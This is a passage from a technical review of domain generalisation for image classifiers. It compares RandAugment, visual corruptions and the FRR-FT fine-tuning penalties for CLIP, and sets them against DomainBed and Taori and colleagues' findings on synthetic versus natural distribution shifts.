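Cugu, Mancini and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Consistency on Visual Corruptions for Single-Source Domain Generalization*, tested RandAugment directly on unseen domains. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 for 30 epochs on the photographs in PACS, then tested it on the other three styles. PACS has seven classes, so random guessing would be about 14% accurate.

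Their own method applies one of 22 visual corruptions to each photograph, at one of five strengths. Nineteen come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark of image damage such as fog, blur, noise and heavy compression. The other three use the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Changing the waves' amplitudes removes much of the colour and texture, while their phases preserve most of the shapes. The table gives accuracy in per cent. AugMix blends several altered copies of an image.

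| Augmentation | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 18.6 | 25.8 | 33.3 |
| AugMix | 63.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 40.8 |
| RandAugment | 67.8 | 28.9 | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| Visual corruptions | 67.2 | 30.3 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| Visual corruptions with attention consistency | 67.8 | 30.3 | 46.4 | 48.2 |

RandAugment averaged 44.57%, more than 11 points above training without augmentation. This strongly supports the idea that random changes help with unseen styles, even though RandAugment can't produce drawings. However, the baseline is weak because it lacked even the usual crops and flips. The RandAugment model also scored 99.2% on new photographs, so it was still far from treating drawings as just another variation of its training images.

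Visual corruptions averaged 47.10%, 2.5 points more than RandAugment. The lead is not large, given standard deviations between runs of 1.7 and 2.3 points, and nearly all of it comes from sketches. The 19 ImageNet-C corruptions without the Fourier changes averaged only 42.1%, less than RandAugment. The Fourier changes alone averaged 34.2%, so the advantage came from combining them with the others. The Fourier changes may help because they remove colour and texture, which sketches also lack.

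The differences shrank on larger datasets. Cugu and colleagues also trained on 7,783 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO and on the photographs in DomainNet, which has 345 classes and about 600,000 images in six styles. RandAugment's gain over no augmentation was 3.6 points on COCO and 2.6 on DomainNet. Visual corruptions beat RandAugment by 2.6 points on COCO but by only 0.3 on DomainNet. The large gain on PACS may therefore be partly due to its small training set of about 1,500 photographs.

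The last row of the table adds a penalty for differences between the model's class activation maps for a photograph and for its corrupted copy. A class activation map records how much each part of the image contributed to the score for a class. A second term discourages concentrated maps for classes that are absent. Comparing the maps works because the corruptions leave objects roughly where they were, but the comparison would need adjusting for RandAugment, which can rotate and shift them.

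Cugu and colleagues also tried penalising differences in the predictions themselves across altered copies of an image, which is closer to functional consistency. Accuracy rose slightly on PACS, from 47.1% to 47.4%, but fell on COCO, from 58.6% to 57.8%, so the penalty did not reliably improve on simply training with those copies.

### The DomainBed objection

The main objection to this research is that well-executed plain training may do just as well. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that inconsistent experiments had made fair comparisons difficult. It introduces DomainBed, a common test setup with seven datasets, nine baseline algorithms and three rules for choosing a model. Carefully implemented plain training, which just minimises the average loss on images from all the training domains, matched the best specialised methods.

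According to *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021), a later study that used DomainBed, every method starts from the same ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and uses the same standard augmentation, optimiser and automated search for settings. The study could not reproduce the published numbers exactly, because the code and random seeds led the search to different settings. This is a reason to distrust small differences between methods, but it is not evidence in favour of the specialised ones.

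In the random-convolution paper, for example, Xu and colleagues list five implementations of plain training on PACS, with average accuracies from 65.3% to 71.5%. This six-point range is wider than the four-point gain from random convolutions, and the best plain result is higher than their own best result from a normally pretrained network. They also chose settings for the digit experiments by accuracy on the unseen test datasets, which a real user could not do. The 19-point gain on digits is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it probably overstates what a user would get.

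Supporters of invented domains can reasonably reply that DomainBed trains on several real domains, so plain training already gets varied images. Choi and colleagues accept that plain training does well in that setting, but warn that it tends to overfit when there is only one source domain. Cugu and colleagues trained only on photographs, and their results fit this explanation.

DomainBed's plain training also includes augmentation, so its success is not evidence against altering images. When Xu and colleagues tried DomainBed's standard augmentation in their own setup, it raised average accuracy on PACS from 66.6% to 67.3%, while random convolutions reached 70.5%. On digits, the standard augmentation reached 56.8% and random convolutions reached 72.9%. With the network and training held constant, the stronger texture changes gave a clear advantage. MixStyle appeared the year after DomainBed,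 so the original comparison did not include it.

The benefit of invented domains therefore depends partly on the training set. The iWildCam photographs come from many camera traps, so ordinary fine-tuning on them already exposes the model to varied lighting and backgrounds. Invented domains can add more for a hospital whose slides all come from one laboratory.

It may also depend on the pretrained model. These experiments used small digit networks, AlexNet and ResNets, and any pretraining was mostly on ImageNet photographs. CLIP's training images almost certainly include many drawings and paintings, so altered images may be more useful for preserving its existing abilities than for teaching it to ignore texture. Yuan and colleagues' 2025 experiments use CLIP, but their main comparisons are with other fine-tuning penalties, so they don't show whether MixStyle or a learned generator would produce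 better surrogates than RandAugment.

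## The case for regularising fine-tuning on augmented images

Yuan and colleagues' method, FRR-FT (functional regularization robust fine-tuning), teaches the model the labels using the ordinary training images and adds two penalties computed using RandAugment copies of those images. The penalties discourage the model from drifting away from pretrained CLIP on the copies and from giving different predictions for an image and its copy.

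### From a distance between functions to a loss

A classifier is a function f that turns an image into a vector with one number per class. To measure how far apart two such functions are, Yuan and colleagues average their squared difference over a distribution of images μ:

‖f − g‖² = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)|² dμ(x)

Because μ is a probability distribution, this is an ordinary average, and a sample of N images gives an estimate of it:

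‖f − g‖² ≈ (1/N) Σ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|²

The result depends on μ. Two models can agree on every photograph and disagree on every sketch, in which case the distance between them is zero under one distribution and large under the other. If μ is the OOD distribution, the squared distance between the model during fine-tuning, f_θ, and the pretrained model, f₀, is the penalty on OOD images described earlier. To estimate it without such images, Yuan and colleagues apply RandAugment to each training image xᵢ and put the result, x̃ᵢ, in its place:

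R_FAR ≈ (1/N) Σ |f_θ(x̃ᵢ) − f₀(x̃ᵢ)|²

This formula is functional alignment. Until the last step of the derivation, the only approximation is sampling error. The last step substitutes RandAugment images for OOD images, and the derivation does not bound the resulting error. The formula therefore measures how far the two models differ on RandAugment images, which is informative about real OOD images only if the augmentations cover the relevant ways those images differ from in-distribution ones.

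Functional alignment has an advantage over training on altered images with labels. If RandAugment turns a zebra almost plain grey, a model trained with labels must still learn to answer "zebra", while an aligned model only has to respond to the grey image as CLIP would.

The second penalty, functional consistency, compares the fine-tuned model's predictions for an image and its copy:

R_FCR = (1/N) Σ KL(f_θ(xᵢ) ‖ f_θ(x̃ᵢ))

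KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when the probability distributions p and q are the same and grows as they diverge. Yuan and colleagues add this consistency term because alignment can only preserve what the pretrained model already does, whereas consistency also uses the new task's data. Images spoilt by augmentation are more of a problem for consistency, because it requires the model's prediction to stay the same after the image is augmented.

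The whole loss is

L = L_CE + λ₁R_FAR + λ₂R_FCR

where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss on the labelled images, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. Each training step draws a batch of images, makes the altered copies, computes the loss and updates the weights of f_θ. The pretrained model stays fixed. A straightforward implementation runs the fine-tuned model on both versions of the batch and the pretrained model on the altered version, so it needs three forward passes instead of one. The finished classifier is no slower than before.

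### The penalties on one image

Suppose the classes are zebra and horse, and the image shows a zebra. On the altered copy, the pretrained model gives probabilities of (0.7, 0.3) and the fine-tuned model gives (0.9, 0.1). On the original, the fine-tuned model gives (0.95, 0.05). The alignment penalty is

(0.9 − 0.7)² + (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.08

and the consistency penalty is

0.95 ln(0.95/0.9) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) ≈ 0.017

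The cross-entropy on the original is −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the total loss is about 0.148, and alignment contributes more than half of it.

For the altered copy, the alignment penalty pulls the predicted zebra probability down from 0.9 towards 0.7, and the consistency penalty pulls it up towards 0.95. The outcome depends on the weights of the two penalties.

Alignment also penalises every departure from the pretrained model, including corrections. If CLIP had given this zebra (0.2, 0.8), the penalty would be 0.98 and would pull the fine-tuned model towards the wrong answer. This suggests that alignment should work best where the pretrained model is fairly accurate.

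The example assumes that f gives probabilities, as the consistency term requires. Yuan and colleagues use f in both penalties but do not say whether the alignment penalty compares probabilities or logits, the raw class scores from which a model calculates probabilities. Logits can differ by much more than probabilities, so the same λ₁ could produce a much stronger penalty if alignment compares logits.

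### Where the idea comes from

Both parts of functional alignment have precedents. Yuan and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Ari Benjamin, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording, on regularising networks in function space, with showing that small changes in weights can cause large changes in outputs. Benjamin and his co-authors limited how far the expected outputs could move at each training step, which reduced forgetting when a network learned several tasks in sequence.

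Regularising fine-tuning on altered images resembles distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. In 2021, Lucas Beyer and colleagues argued that distillation should be treated as function matching, with the teacher and student receiving exactly the same altered images. Functional alignment matches outputs in this way, using the pretrained model as the teacher. Unlike the student in ordinary distillation, however, a fine-tuned model has to depart from its teacher to learn the new task.

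### Rival ways to stay close to the pretrained model

Several other penalties also keep the model near its starting point. They differ in what they compare and in which images they use.

| Method | What the penalty compares | Images used |
|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | The weights: ‖θ − θ₀‖² | None |
| LDIFS | The image features | Training images |
| CAR-FT | Probabilities over captions that describe an image's context, such as its style | Training images |
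| Lipsum-FT | Scores for how well the image matches random strings of text | Training images |
| TRACER | Features and similarities, compared with an average of the model's own earlier states | Training images |
| DiVE | How far each image and caption vector has moved | A separate collection of captioned images |
| Functional alignment | The class outputs | RandAugment copies of the training images |

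Lipsum-FT is the closest to functional alignment. Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, generate M random texts t₁, …, t_M at each training step. They compute the inner product of each text vector with the image vector, and penalise

(1/2M) Σ (⟨h(tₘ), g_θ(x)⟩ − ⟨h(tₘ), g₀(x)⟩)²

where g_θ and g₀ are the fine-tuned and pretrained image encoders and h is the text encoder. They use 80 texts of eight tokens each. The idea is to preserve CLIP's general connection between images and language, beyond the class names of one task. Functional alignment has the same squared form, but it uses the actual classes and altered images.

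To support their case for constraining outputs, Yuan and colleagues moved a pretrained CLIP model in ten random directions in each of four spaces (weights, features, logits and functions) and measured accuracy on ImageNet and four related test sets. Changes in function space reduced accuracy much less than changes of the same nominal size in the other spaces. This is weak evidence, because a step of 0.1 in weights is not comparable to a step of 0.1 in outputs. Accuracy also depends only on the outputs, so a small change in outputs is bound to have little effect on it.

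Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *TRACER*. They trained a small image-text model on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on coloured digits, where colour predicted the new label. Direct fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the original digits from 96.8% to 59.0%. By their measure, forgetting was 37.9% with direct fine-tuning, 13.6% with a penalty on the weights and 1.8% with distillation from the fixed pretrained model. So matching the pretrained model's behaviour worked better than staying close to its weights. However, this experiment did not need altered images for the penalty.

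Another reason to look beyond the training images is that a penalty on them alone might miss some of the changes in features. In Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion, fine-tuning changes features mainly along the directions of the training data. When Nam and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the photographs in DomainNet, the features of paintings, sketches and other unseen styles changed more than those of photographs. RandAugment cannot produce paintings or sketches, so its images may not capture these changes either.

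Two newer methods tie the model less strictly to the pretrained one. In a linear analysis, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues show that, within the directions that the training data cover, distillation from a fixed teacher mixes the old solution, with weight λ/(1 + λ), and the new one, with weight 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model stops halfway between them. TRACER therefore uses a moving teacher, a weighted average of all the model's states since fine-tuning began. Functional alignment keeps a fixed teacher, so the same objection applies to it wherever CLIP is wrong.

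*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi et al., 2025) introduces DiVE. For each image and caption in a reference collection, DiVE subtracts the pretrained model's vector from the fine-tuned model's vector. One penalty pushes all these differences towards a common average, and a second pushes each image's difference towards that of its caption. The vectors can then shift together while keeping their relative positions, which restricts the model less than keeping every vector fixed. But DiVE needs extra captioned images, whereas FRR-FT needs only the training set.

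### Results on ImageNet

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of CLIP on ImageNet for ten epochs. One uses a ResNet-50 as its image encoder. The other three use vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are networks of the same size, with patches 32 and 16 pixels wide respectively, and ViT-L/14 is a larger network. The table gives ID accuracy followed by average accuracy on four OOD sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch.

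| Image encoder | Zero-shot | Plain fine-tuning | FRR-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.84 / 43.56 | 76.23 / 41.59 | 76.92 / 46.29 |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.34 / 49.79 | 76.17 / 45.39 | 78.98 / 52.17 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.33 / 59.44 | 81.27 / 54.10 | 83.28 / 63.04 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.55 / 72.02 | 85.26 / 67.44 | 86.77 / 74.25 |

FRR-FT beat plain fine-tuning on both measures with every encoder, and its OOD average was higher than the zero-shot model's. With ViT-B/32, its OOD accuracy was 6.8 points higher than plain fine-tuning's and 2.4 points higher than zero-shot CLIP's. Yuan and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs, but differences of this size, in the same direction for four encoders, are unlikely to be due to chance.

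The average conceals a pattern, however. The next table gives the change in accuracy from zero-shot CLIP to FRR-FT on each OOD set.

| Image encoder | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +13.58 | −1.56 | −1.61 | +4.49 |
| ViT-B/32 | +11.66 | −3.05 | −2.63 | +3.55 |
| ViT-B/16 | +11.81 | −2.16 | +0.23 | +4.51 |
| ViT-L/14 | +8.44 | −1.24 | −1.25 | +2.96 |

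With FRR-FT, accuracy fell on ImageNet-R for all four encoders and on ImageNet-A for three. The largest gains were on ImageNet-V2, but plain fine-tuning alone provided 8.5 of the 11.7 points gained with ViT-B/32. On the other three sets, FRR-FT with ViT-B/32 averaged 47.0%, slightly below the zero-shot model's 47.7%. With the other encoders, its average was 0.2 to 0.9 points above the zero-shot model's.

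FRR-FT therefore mostly preserves CLIP's robustness during fine-tuning on ImageNet. That is still valuable, since plain fine-tuning lowered the ViT-B/32 average on those three sets to 39.0%. But the results do not show that training on RandAugment images makes the model much better than CLIP at recognising paintings or unusual photographs. The consistent gain on sketches is the best evidence that it improves on CLIP's robustness at all.

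Yuan and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on one task lowers accuracy on others. They fine-tuned CLIP on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-use classes, and tested it on 11 other datasets. With ViT-B/32, plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.8% to 82.3%, while FRR-FT kept it at 89.9%. FRR-FT stayed within a fraction of a percentage point of zero-shot accuracy on most of the other sets. Yuan and colleagues do not report accuracy on EuroSAT, so the model may have kept its old abilities partly by learning less of the new task.

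### How strong the rival results were

The comparison with rival methods is less convincing than the comparison with zero-shot CLIP. Yuan and colleagues reran the earlier methods under their own training settings, and several scored much lower than in other papers. The table gives ID and average OOD accuracy for ViT-B/16 on the same four OOD sets. In the last column, the results for plain fine-tuning, L2-SP and Lipsum-FT come from Nam and colleagues, those for CAR-FT, CaRot and TRACER from Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, and those for DiVE from Suzuki and colleagues. CaRot combines CLIP's original training objective with distillation from a moving average of the model.

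| Method | In the FRR-FT paper | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3 / 54.1 | 82.8 / 57.1 |
| L2-SP | 75.5 / 62.4 | 82.9 / 57.3 |
| CAR-FT | 82.7 / 59.3 | 83.3 / 63.0 |
| Lipsum-FT | 81.4 / 54.6 | 83.3 / 62.7 |
| CaRot | 82.8 / 58.9 | 83.2 / 64.0 |
| FRR-FT | 83.3 / 63.0 | – |
| DiVE | – | 82.5 / 64.7 |
| TRACER | – | 82.8 / 65.5 |

In the FRR-FT paper, Lipsum-FT is hardly better than plain fine-tuning. The scores reported in the Lipsum-FT paper are within half a point of FRR-FT's on OOD data and equal to them on ID data. The pattern is the same for ViT-B/32. The FRR-FT paper reports 76.3% on ID data and 45.3% on OOD data for Lipsum-FT, while the Lipsum-FT paper reports 79.4% and 52.1%. FRR-FT scores 52.2% on OOD data.

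The learning rate may explain part of the gap. Yuan and colleagues used a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁵, and Nam and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁵ for roughly the same number of epochs. When Nam and colleagues varied the learning rate of plain fine-tuning, the higher value gave lower OOD accuracy. The two L2-SP results also seem to come from very different penalty strengths, since one keeps CLIP's robustness but loses ID accuracy, while the other keeps ID accuracy but loses robustness.

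Weight averaging is a strong competitor too. Nam and colleagues averaged the weights of a plainly fine-tuned ViT-B/16 (60%) and zero-shot CLIP (40%) and reached 82.1% accuracy on ID data and 63.1% on OOD data. FRR-FT has about the same OOD accuracy and is 1.2 points better on ID data. Yuan and colleagues report further gains from combining the two approaches, averaging the weights of an FRR-FT model with those of the pretrained one.

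FRR-FT is competitive on ImageNet, but there is no clear evidence that it outperforms penalties that use only the training images. DiVE and TRACER have higher OOD averages, with slightly lower ID accuracy.

### Camera traps and satellite images

On iWildCam, zero-shot CLIP has little accuracy to preserve. The table gives macro F1 at unseen camera traps.

| Image encoder | Zero-shot | Plain fine-tuning | Best rival | FRR-FT |
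|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.22 | 15.43 | 29.03 | 29.07 |
| ViT-B/32 | 7.32 | 20.41 | 28.88 | 32.41 |
| ViT-B/16 | 10.99 | 22.30 | 37.24 | 39.31 |
| ViT-L/14 | 12.10 | 45.35 | 45.95 | 43.44 |

FRR-FT greatly improved the three smaller models but lowered ViT-L/14's score by 1.9 points. That model's accuracy still rose from 76.3% to 77.8%, so it probably became better at common animals and worse at rare ones.

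The large gains also start from weak baselines. With standard training, Koh and colleagues' network scored 31.0 at unseen traps, about twice the score of the plainly fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50 here and more than that model scored with FRR-FT. On new photographs from the training traps, Yuan and colleagues' ViT-B/16 scored 32.8 with plain fine-tuning and 51.7 with FRR-FT, but *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Kang and Ryu, 2026) lists 50.3 for plain fine-tuning of the same encoder. Much of FRR-FT's apparent benefit may therefore come from compensating for a poor training set-up. The benefit to macro F1 disappears with ViT-L/14, the only model with a strong baseline.

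On FMoW, the gains were small but more consistent. OOD accuracy rose from 52.4% to 54.7% with ResNet-50, from 56.5% to 58.2% with ViT-B/32, from 61.2% to 62.2% with ViT-B/16, and from 66.3% to 67.3% with ViT-L/14. These figures are top-1 accuracy, not the worst-region accuracy usual for WILDS, so they do not show whether the worst-performing region improved.

### What each penalty contributes

Yuan and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two penalties, but their text and table give opposite rankings of the penalties on ImageNet. In the text, ViT-B/32 reaches 48.5% OOD accuracy with consistency alone and at least the zero-shot level of 49.8% with alignment alone. The table lists 48.50% for alignment and 51.67% for consistency. The text repeats its ranking elsewhere, so the table's labels may be swapped. The figures below are OOD accuracy and keep the table's labels.

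| Dataset and encoder | Plain fine-tuning | Labelled alignment | Labelled consistency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 45.39 | 48.50 | 51.67 | 52.17 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 54.10 | 58.77 | 62.66 | 63.04 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.59 | 44.24 | 46.06 | 46.29 |
| iWildCam, ViT-B/32 | 60.15 | 70.56 | 70.84 | 72.49 |
| iWildCam, ViT-B/16 | 64.13 | 75.74 | 76.99 | 78.29 |
| iWildCam, ResNet-50 | 58.14 | 68.79 | 48.93 | 69.44 |
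| FMoW, ViT-B/32 | 56.45 | 58.24 | 56.82 | 58.22 |
| FMoW, ViT-B/16 | 61.19 | 62.38 | 60.93 | 62.17 |
| FMoW, ResNet-50 | 52.35 | 54.08 | 38.47 | 54.66 |

On ImageNet, one penalty produces nearly all of the gain, and the other adds at most half a point. If the text is right, the important one is the alignment penalty, which would fit the idea that FRR-FT works by preserving CLIP's knowledge.

The penalty labelled consistency performs badly in some runs. With ResNet-50, it lowers accuracy by 9 points on iWildCam and by 14 on FMoW. With ViT-B/32 on FMoW, the table lists its accuracy as 32.3% on ID data and 56.8% on OOD data. No other fine-tuned model in the FMoW results does so much worse on ID data than on OOD data, so the result may be a misprint or come from a failed run.

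Either penalty could cause such failures. A model can satisfy the consistency penalty by giving every image the same vague answer. But if the labels are reversed throughout, the failures come from the alignment penalty, which would be pulling the ResNet-50 towards a pretrained model that is right on only 10% of the OOD images in iWildCam and 16% in FMoW. Whether the labels are reversed matters to users because it determines which penalty is risky on specialised data.

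The claim that both penalties together always work best does not hold either. On FMoW, the penalty labelled alignment does better alone than in combination for both transformers, but only by 0.02 and 0.21 points.

Under either reading, alignment raised the OOD accuracy of both transformers on iWildCam by at least ten points, even though zero-shot CLIP identifies only 13% to 15% of those images correctly. Ordinary regularisation is a likelier explanation for so large a gain than the preservation of CLIP's knowledge. Matching a second set of outputs may stop the model from fitting the training photographs too closely, even when many of those outputs are wrong.

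Other results support this explanation. CaRot, which does not use RandAugment images as surrogates, raised ViT-B/16's accuracy at unseen traps from 64.1% to 75.3%, a gain of about 11 points compared with FRR-FT's 14. LDIFS, CAR-FT and Lipsum-FT were within about a point of CaRot. On ImageNet, *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports that a penalty favouring simpler functions improved on plain fine-tuning of both ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. This penalty does not train the model to match the pretrained model's outputs.

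### The missing controls

Yuan and colleagues do not report N, M, the software or the penalty weights λ₁ and λ₂, so the strength of the alterations is unknown. It is also unclear how they chose the weights. If they used ID accuracy, another user could do the same, but if they used the OOD test sets, the results would overstate what a user could expect.

The most informative missing experiment would compute the alignment penalty on the unaltered training images. If the penalty worked equally well there, RandAugment would be unnecessary for alignment. Results from other papers do not settle the question. Nam and colleagues tried ordinary distillation on the training images, and ViT-B/16 reached an OOD average of 59.6%, well below FRR-FT's 63.0%. But Tan and colleagues' version of distillation, with the same size of CLIP, beat the zero-shot model by 3.9 points on five OOD sets, compared with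 FRR-FT's gain of 3.6 points on four.

The form of the penalty could explain some of this variation. When Nam and colleagues replaced the KL divergence in CAR-FT with a squared difference, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 43.7% to 49.2%. Functional alignment also uses a squared difference, so an experiment would have to keep the formula fixed and change only the images.

A second control would be plain fine-tuning on labelled RandAugment images, to show whether the model needs the penalties or whether more varied images are enough. Oh and colleagues come closest to testing this. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with their own contrastive method, which compares images with captions and does not penalise departures from pretrained CLIP. Changing the augmentation from random crops to RandAugment, with two operations per image, raised ID accuracy from 78.0% to 78.6%. Average accuracy on the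 four OOD sets that Yuan and colleagues used rose from 49.2% to 51.3%, less than a point below FRR-FT's average.

This suggests that labelled RandAugment images could provide much of the same benefit, although the contrastive method also contributes to the score. FRR-FT scored 4.6 points higher than the method of Oh and colleagues on ImageNet-R, where CLIP's existing knowledge of artistic styles is most useful, but 2.9 points lower on ImageNet-A.

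Yuan and colleagues also did not try any augmentation other than RandAugment in the penalties. If random crops worked as well, RandAugment's variety would not matter much. If random convolutions or the visual corruptions from the previous section worked better, the choice of surrogate would matter a great deal. Trying several strengths of RandAugment would also help show how much the choice matters.

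Finally, an experiment could compute the penalty on real images from elsewhere. For iWildCam, it could use the unlabelled photographs that Sagawa and colleagues collected from other traps, and the difference in accuracy would show how much the model loses by using surrogates. Suzuki and colleagues include a rough equivalent for ImageNet. They tested SnD, which keeps CLIP's image vectors fixed on a separate collection of real captioned images. With ViT-B/16, SnD averaged 62.2% on the same four OOD sets, slightly less than FRR-FT. The training methods differ, so this is not a direct comparison, but it gives no sign that real images are automatically better inputs for such a penalty.

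## The case that synthetic changes do not stand for natural ones

Altered images can substitute for OOD data only if a model's behaviour on one carries over to the other. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested this on a large scale and found that it usually does not. They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. By the paper's count, 78 classifiers had standard ImageNet training, 86 had some treatment meant to make them more robust, such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 had learned from much more data than ImageNet contains. (These figures add up to only 194.)

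The synthetic shifts include 38 types of corruption (such as noise, blur, simulated fog and JPEG compression), an artistically restyled test set and several adversarial attacks. Three of the seven natural shifts are ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The other four come from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, which each provide one test on single frames and one on groups of neighbouring frames that look alike to people. A model fails on a group if it misclassifies any frame in it.

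### Separating robustness from accuracy

A classifier that does better on standard images usually does better on shifted ones too, so accuracy on shifted images alone is a poor measure of robustness. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

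To separate the two effects, they plotted each standard model's accuracy on the shifted set against its accuracy on the original set and fitted a line. The line gives β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with standard accuracy x. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that expectation:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The fit uses the logit of each accuracy, ln(a/(1 − a)), so a one-point gain counts for more near 100% than near 50%. The line closely fits the results for both ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and ObjectNet (r² = 0.95).

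Suppose the line predicts 69% for a model with A's standard accuracy and 81% for one with B's. A's effective robustness is then 75 − 69 = +6 points, and B's is 76 − 81 = −5 points.

A high value of ρ does not make a treatment useful, because the treatment may lower accuracy everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a treated model f′ with the same model f before treatment:

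τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

If A were a treated version of B, τ would be 75 − 76 = −1. The treatment would have lifted the model well above the line but made it slightly worse on the shifted images. Adversarial training had this effect in practice. On groups of frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average τ of −8.5.

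### What the treatments achieved

Most treatments left models close to the line on natural shifts. The table compares some of the collection's RandAugment-trained networks with related models. The third column gives average accuracy over the corruptions, and the last gives effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 in percentage points.

| Network and training | ImageNet | Corruptions | ρ on ImageNet-V2 |
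|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5, standard | 83.1 | 60.3 | 0.17 |
| EfficientNet-B5, AutoAugment | 83.6 | 62.3 | 0.25 |
| EfficientNet-B5, RandAugment | 83.5 | 63.4 | 0.08 |
| EfficientNet-B7, AutoAugment | 84.3 | 62.8 | 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B7, RandAugment | 84.7 | 69.1 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.53 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | 0.73 |
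| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.08 |

With EfficientNet-B7, RandAugment is more than six points ahead of AutoAugment on corrupted images, but on ImageNet-V2 both networks score almost exactly what their ImageNet accuracy predicts. The differences among the ResNet-50s are also small, given that ordinary ResNet-50s with about 76% accuracy on ImageNet range from −0.77 to 0.31. RandAugment still helps on ImageNet-V2, because it raises ImageNet accuracy and the two accuracies rise together. But the shift lowers the network's accuracy as much as it would for any other classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy.

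A few simple alterations did help on one natural shift. On single frames from YTBB-Robust, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave a ρ of 5.4 points and a τ of 6.3, and training with Gaussian noise gave 3.6 and 4.0. Online video is often noisy and heavily compressed, which may explain these gains. But the line fits this dataset less well than the others, and the same models showed no such benefit elsewhere.

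Larger and more varied training data was the only treatment that helped across several natural shifts, but the gains on ImageNet-V2 were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness (ρ) of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23, so quantity alone was not enough. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's images, and on 125 to 500 of its classes. Accuracy fell with less data but effective robustness did not change, so more images of the same kind apparently improve accuracy without making a model more robust than its accuracy predicts.

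### Correlations and their limits

Taori and colleagues then tested whether, among the treated models and the models with extra data, those that did well on synthetic shifts also did well on natural ones. The table gives the correlations between synthetic robustness and effective robustness on five natural test sets. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 that they have no linear relationship. The team added the last row, ImageNet-R, in reply to a rival study.

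| Natural test set | Image corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Robustness to synthetic corruptions barely predicts robustness to the natural shifts in ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. It predicts robustness on video frames better, which suggests that synthetic and natural shifts have something in common.

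These figures are for averages over many corruptions. Taori and colleagues state that a particular synthetic shift could still predict a particular natural one even if the average correlates only weakly, and their breakdown contains some examples. Effective robustness to brightness changes had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 and 0.48 on ObjectNet. For fog, the correlations with effective robustness on groups of video frames were negative, at about −0.6.

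The brightness results come from a published set of altered images stored as JPEG files. When Taori and colleagues applied brightness changes in memory, without saving the images, the correlations fell to 0.34 and 0.11, so JPEG compression may account for much of the relationship.

A correlation also doesn't show that training on an alteration will help. A ResNet-50 trained with brightness changes had a ρ of −0.28 on ImageNet-V2, hardly different from the −0.36 of a comparable model trained without them. Surrogate OOD samples are useful only if training on them improves robustness, so a synthetic shift could be a useful test of robustness and still be useless in a training penalty. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) later confirmed that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others.

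### The reply from ImageNet-R

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) wrote *The Many Faces of Robustness* partly in reply to an early version of this work. They collected ImageNet-R, the set of renditions, and used it to test two kinds of augmentation. AugMix combines simple operations at random and blends the results. RandAugment uses many of the same operations, such as posterize, solarize and translation.

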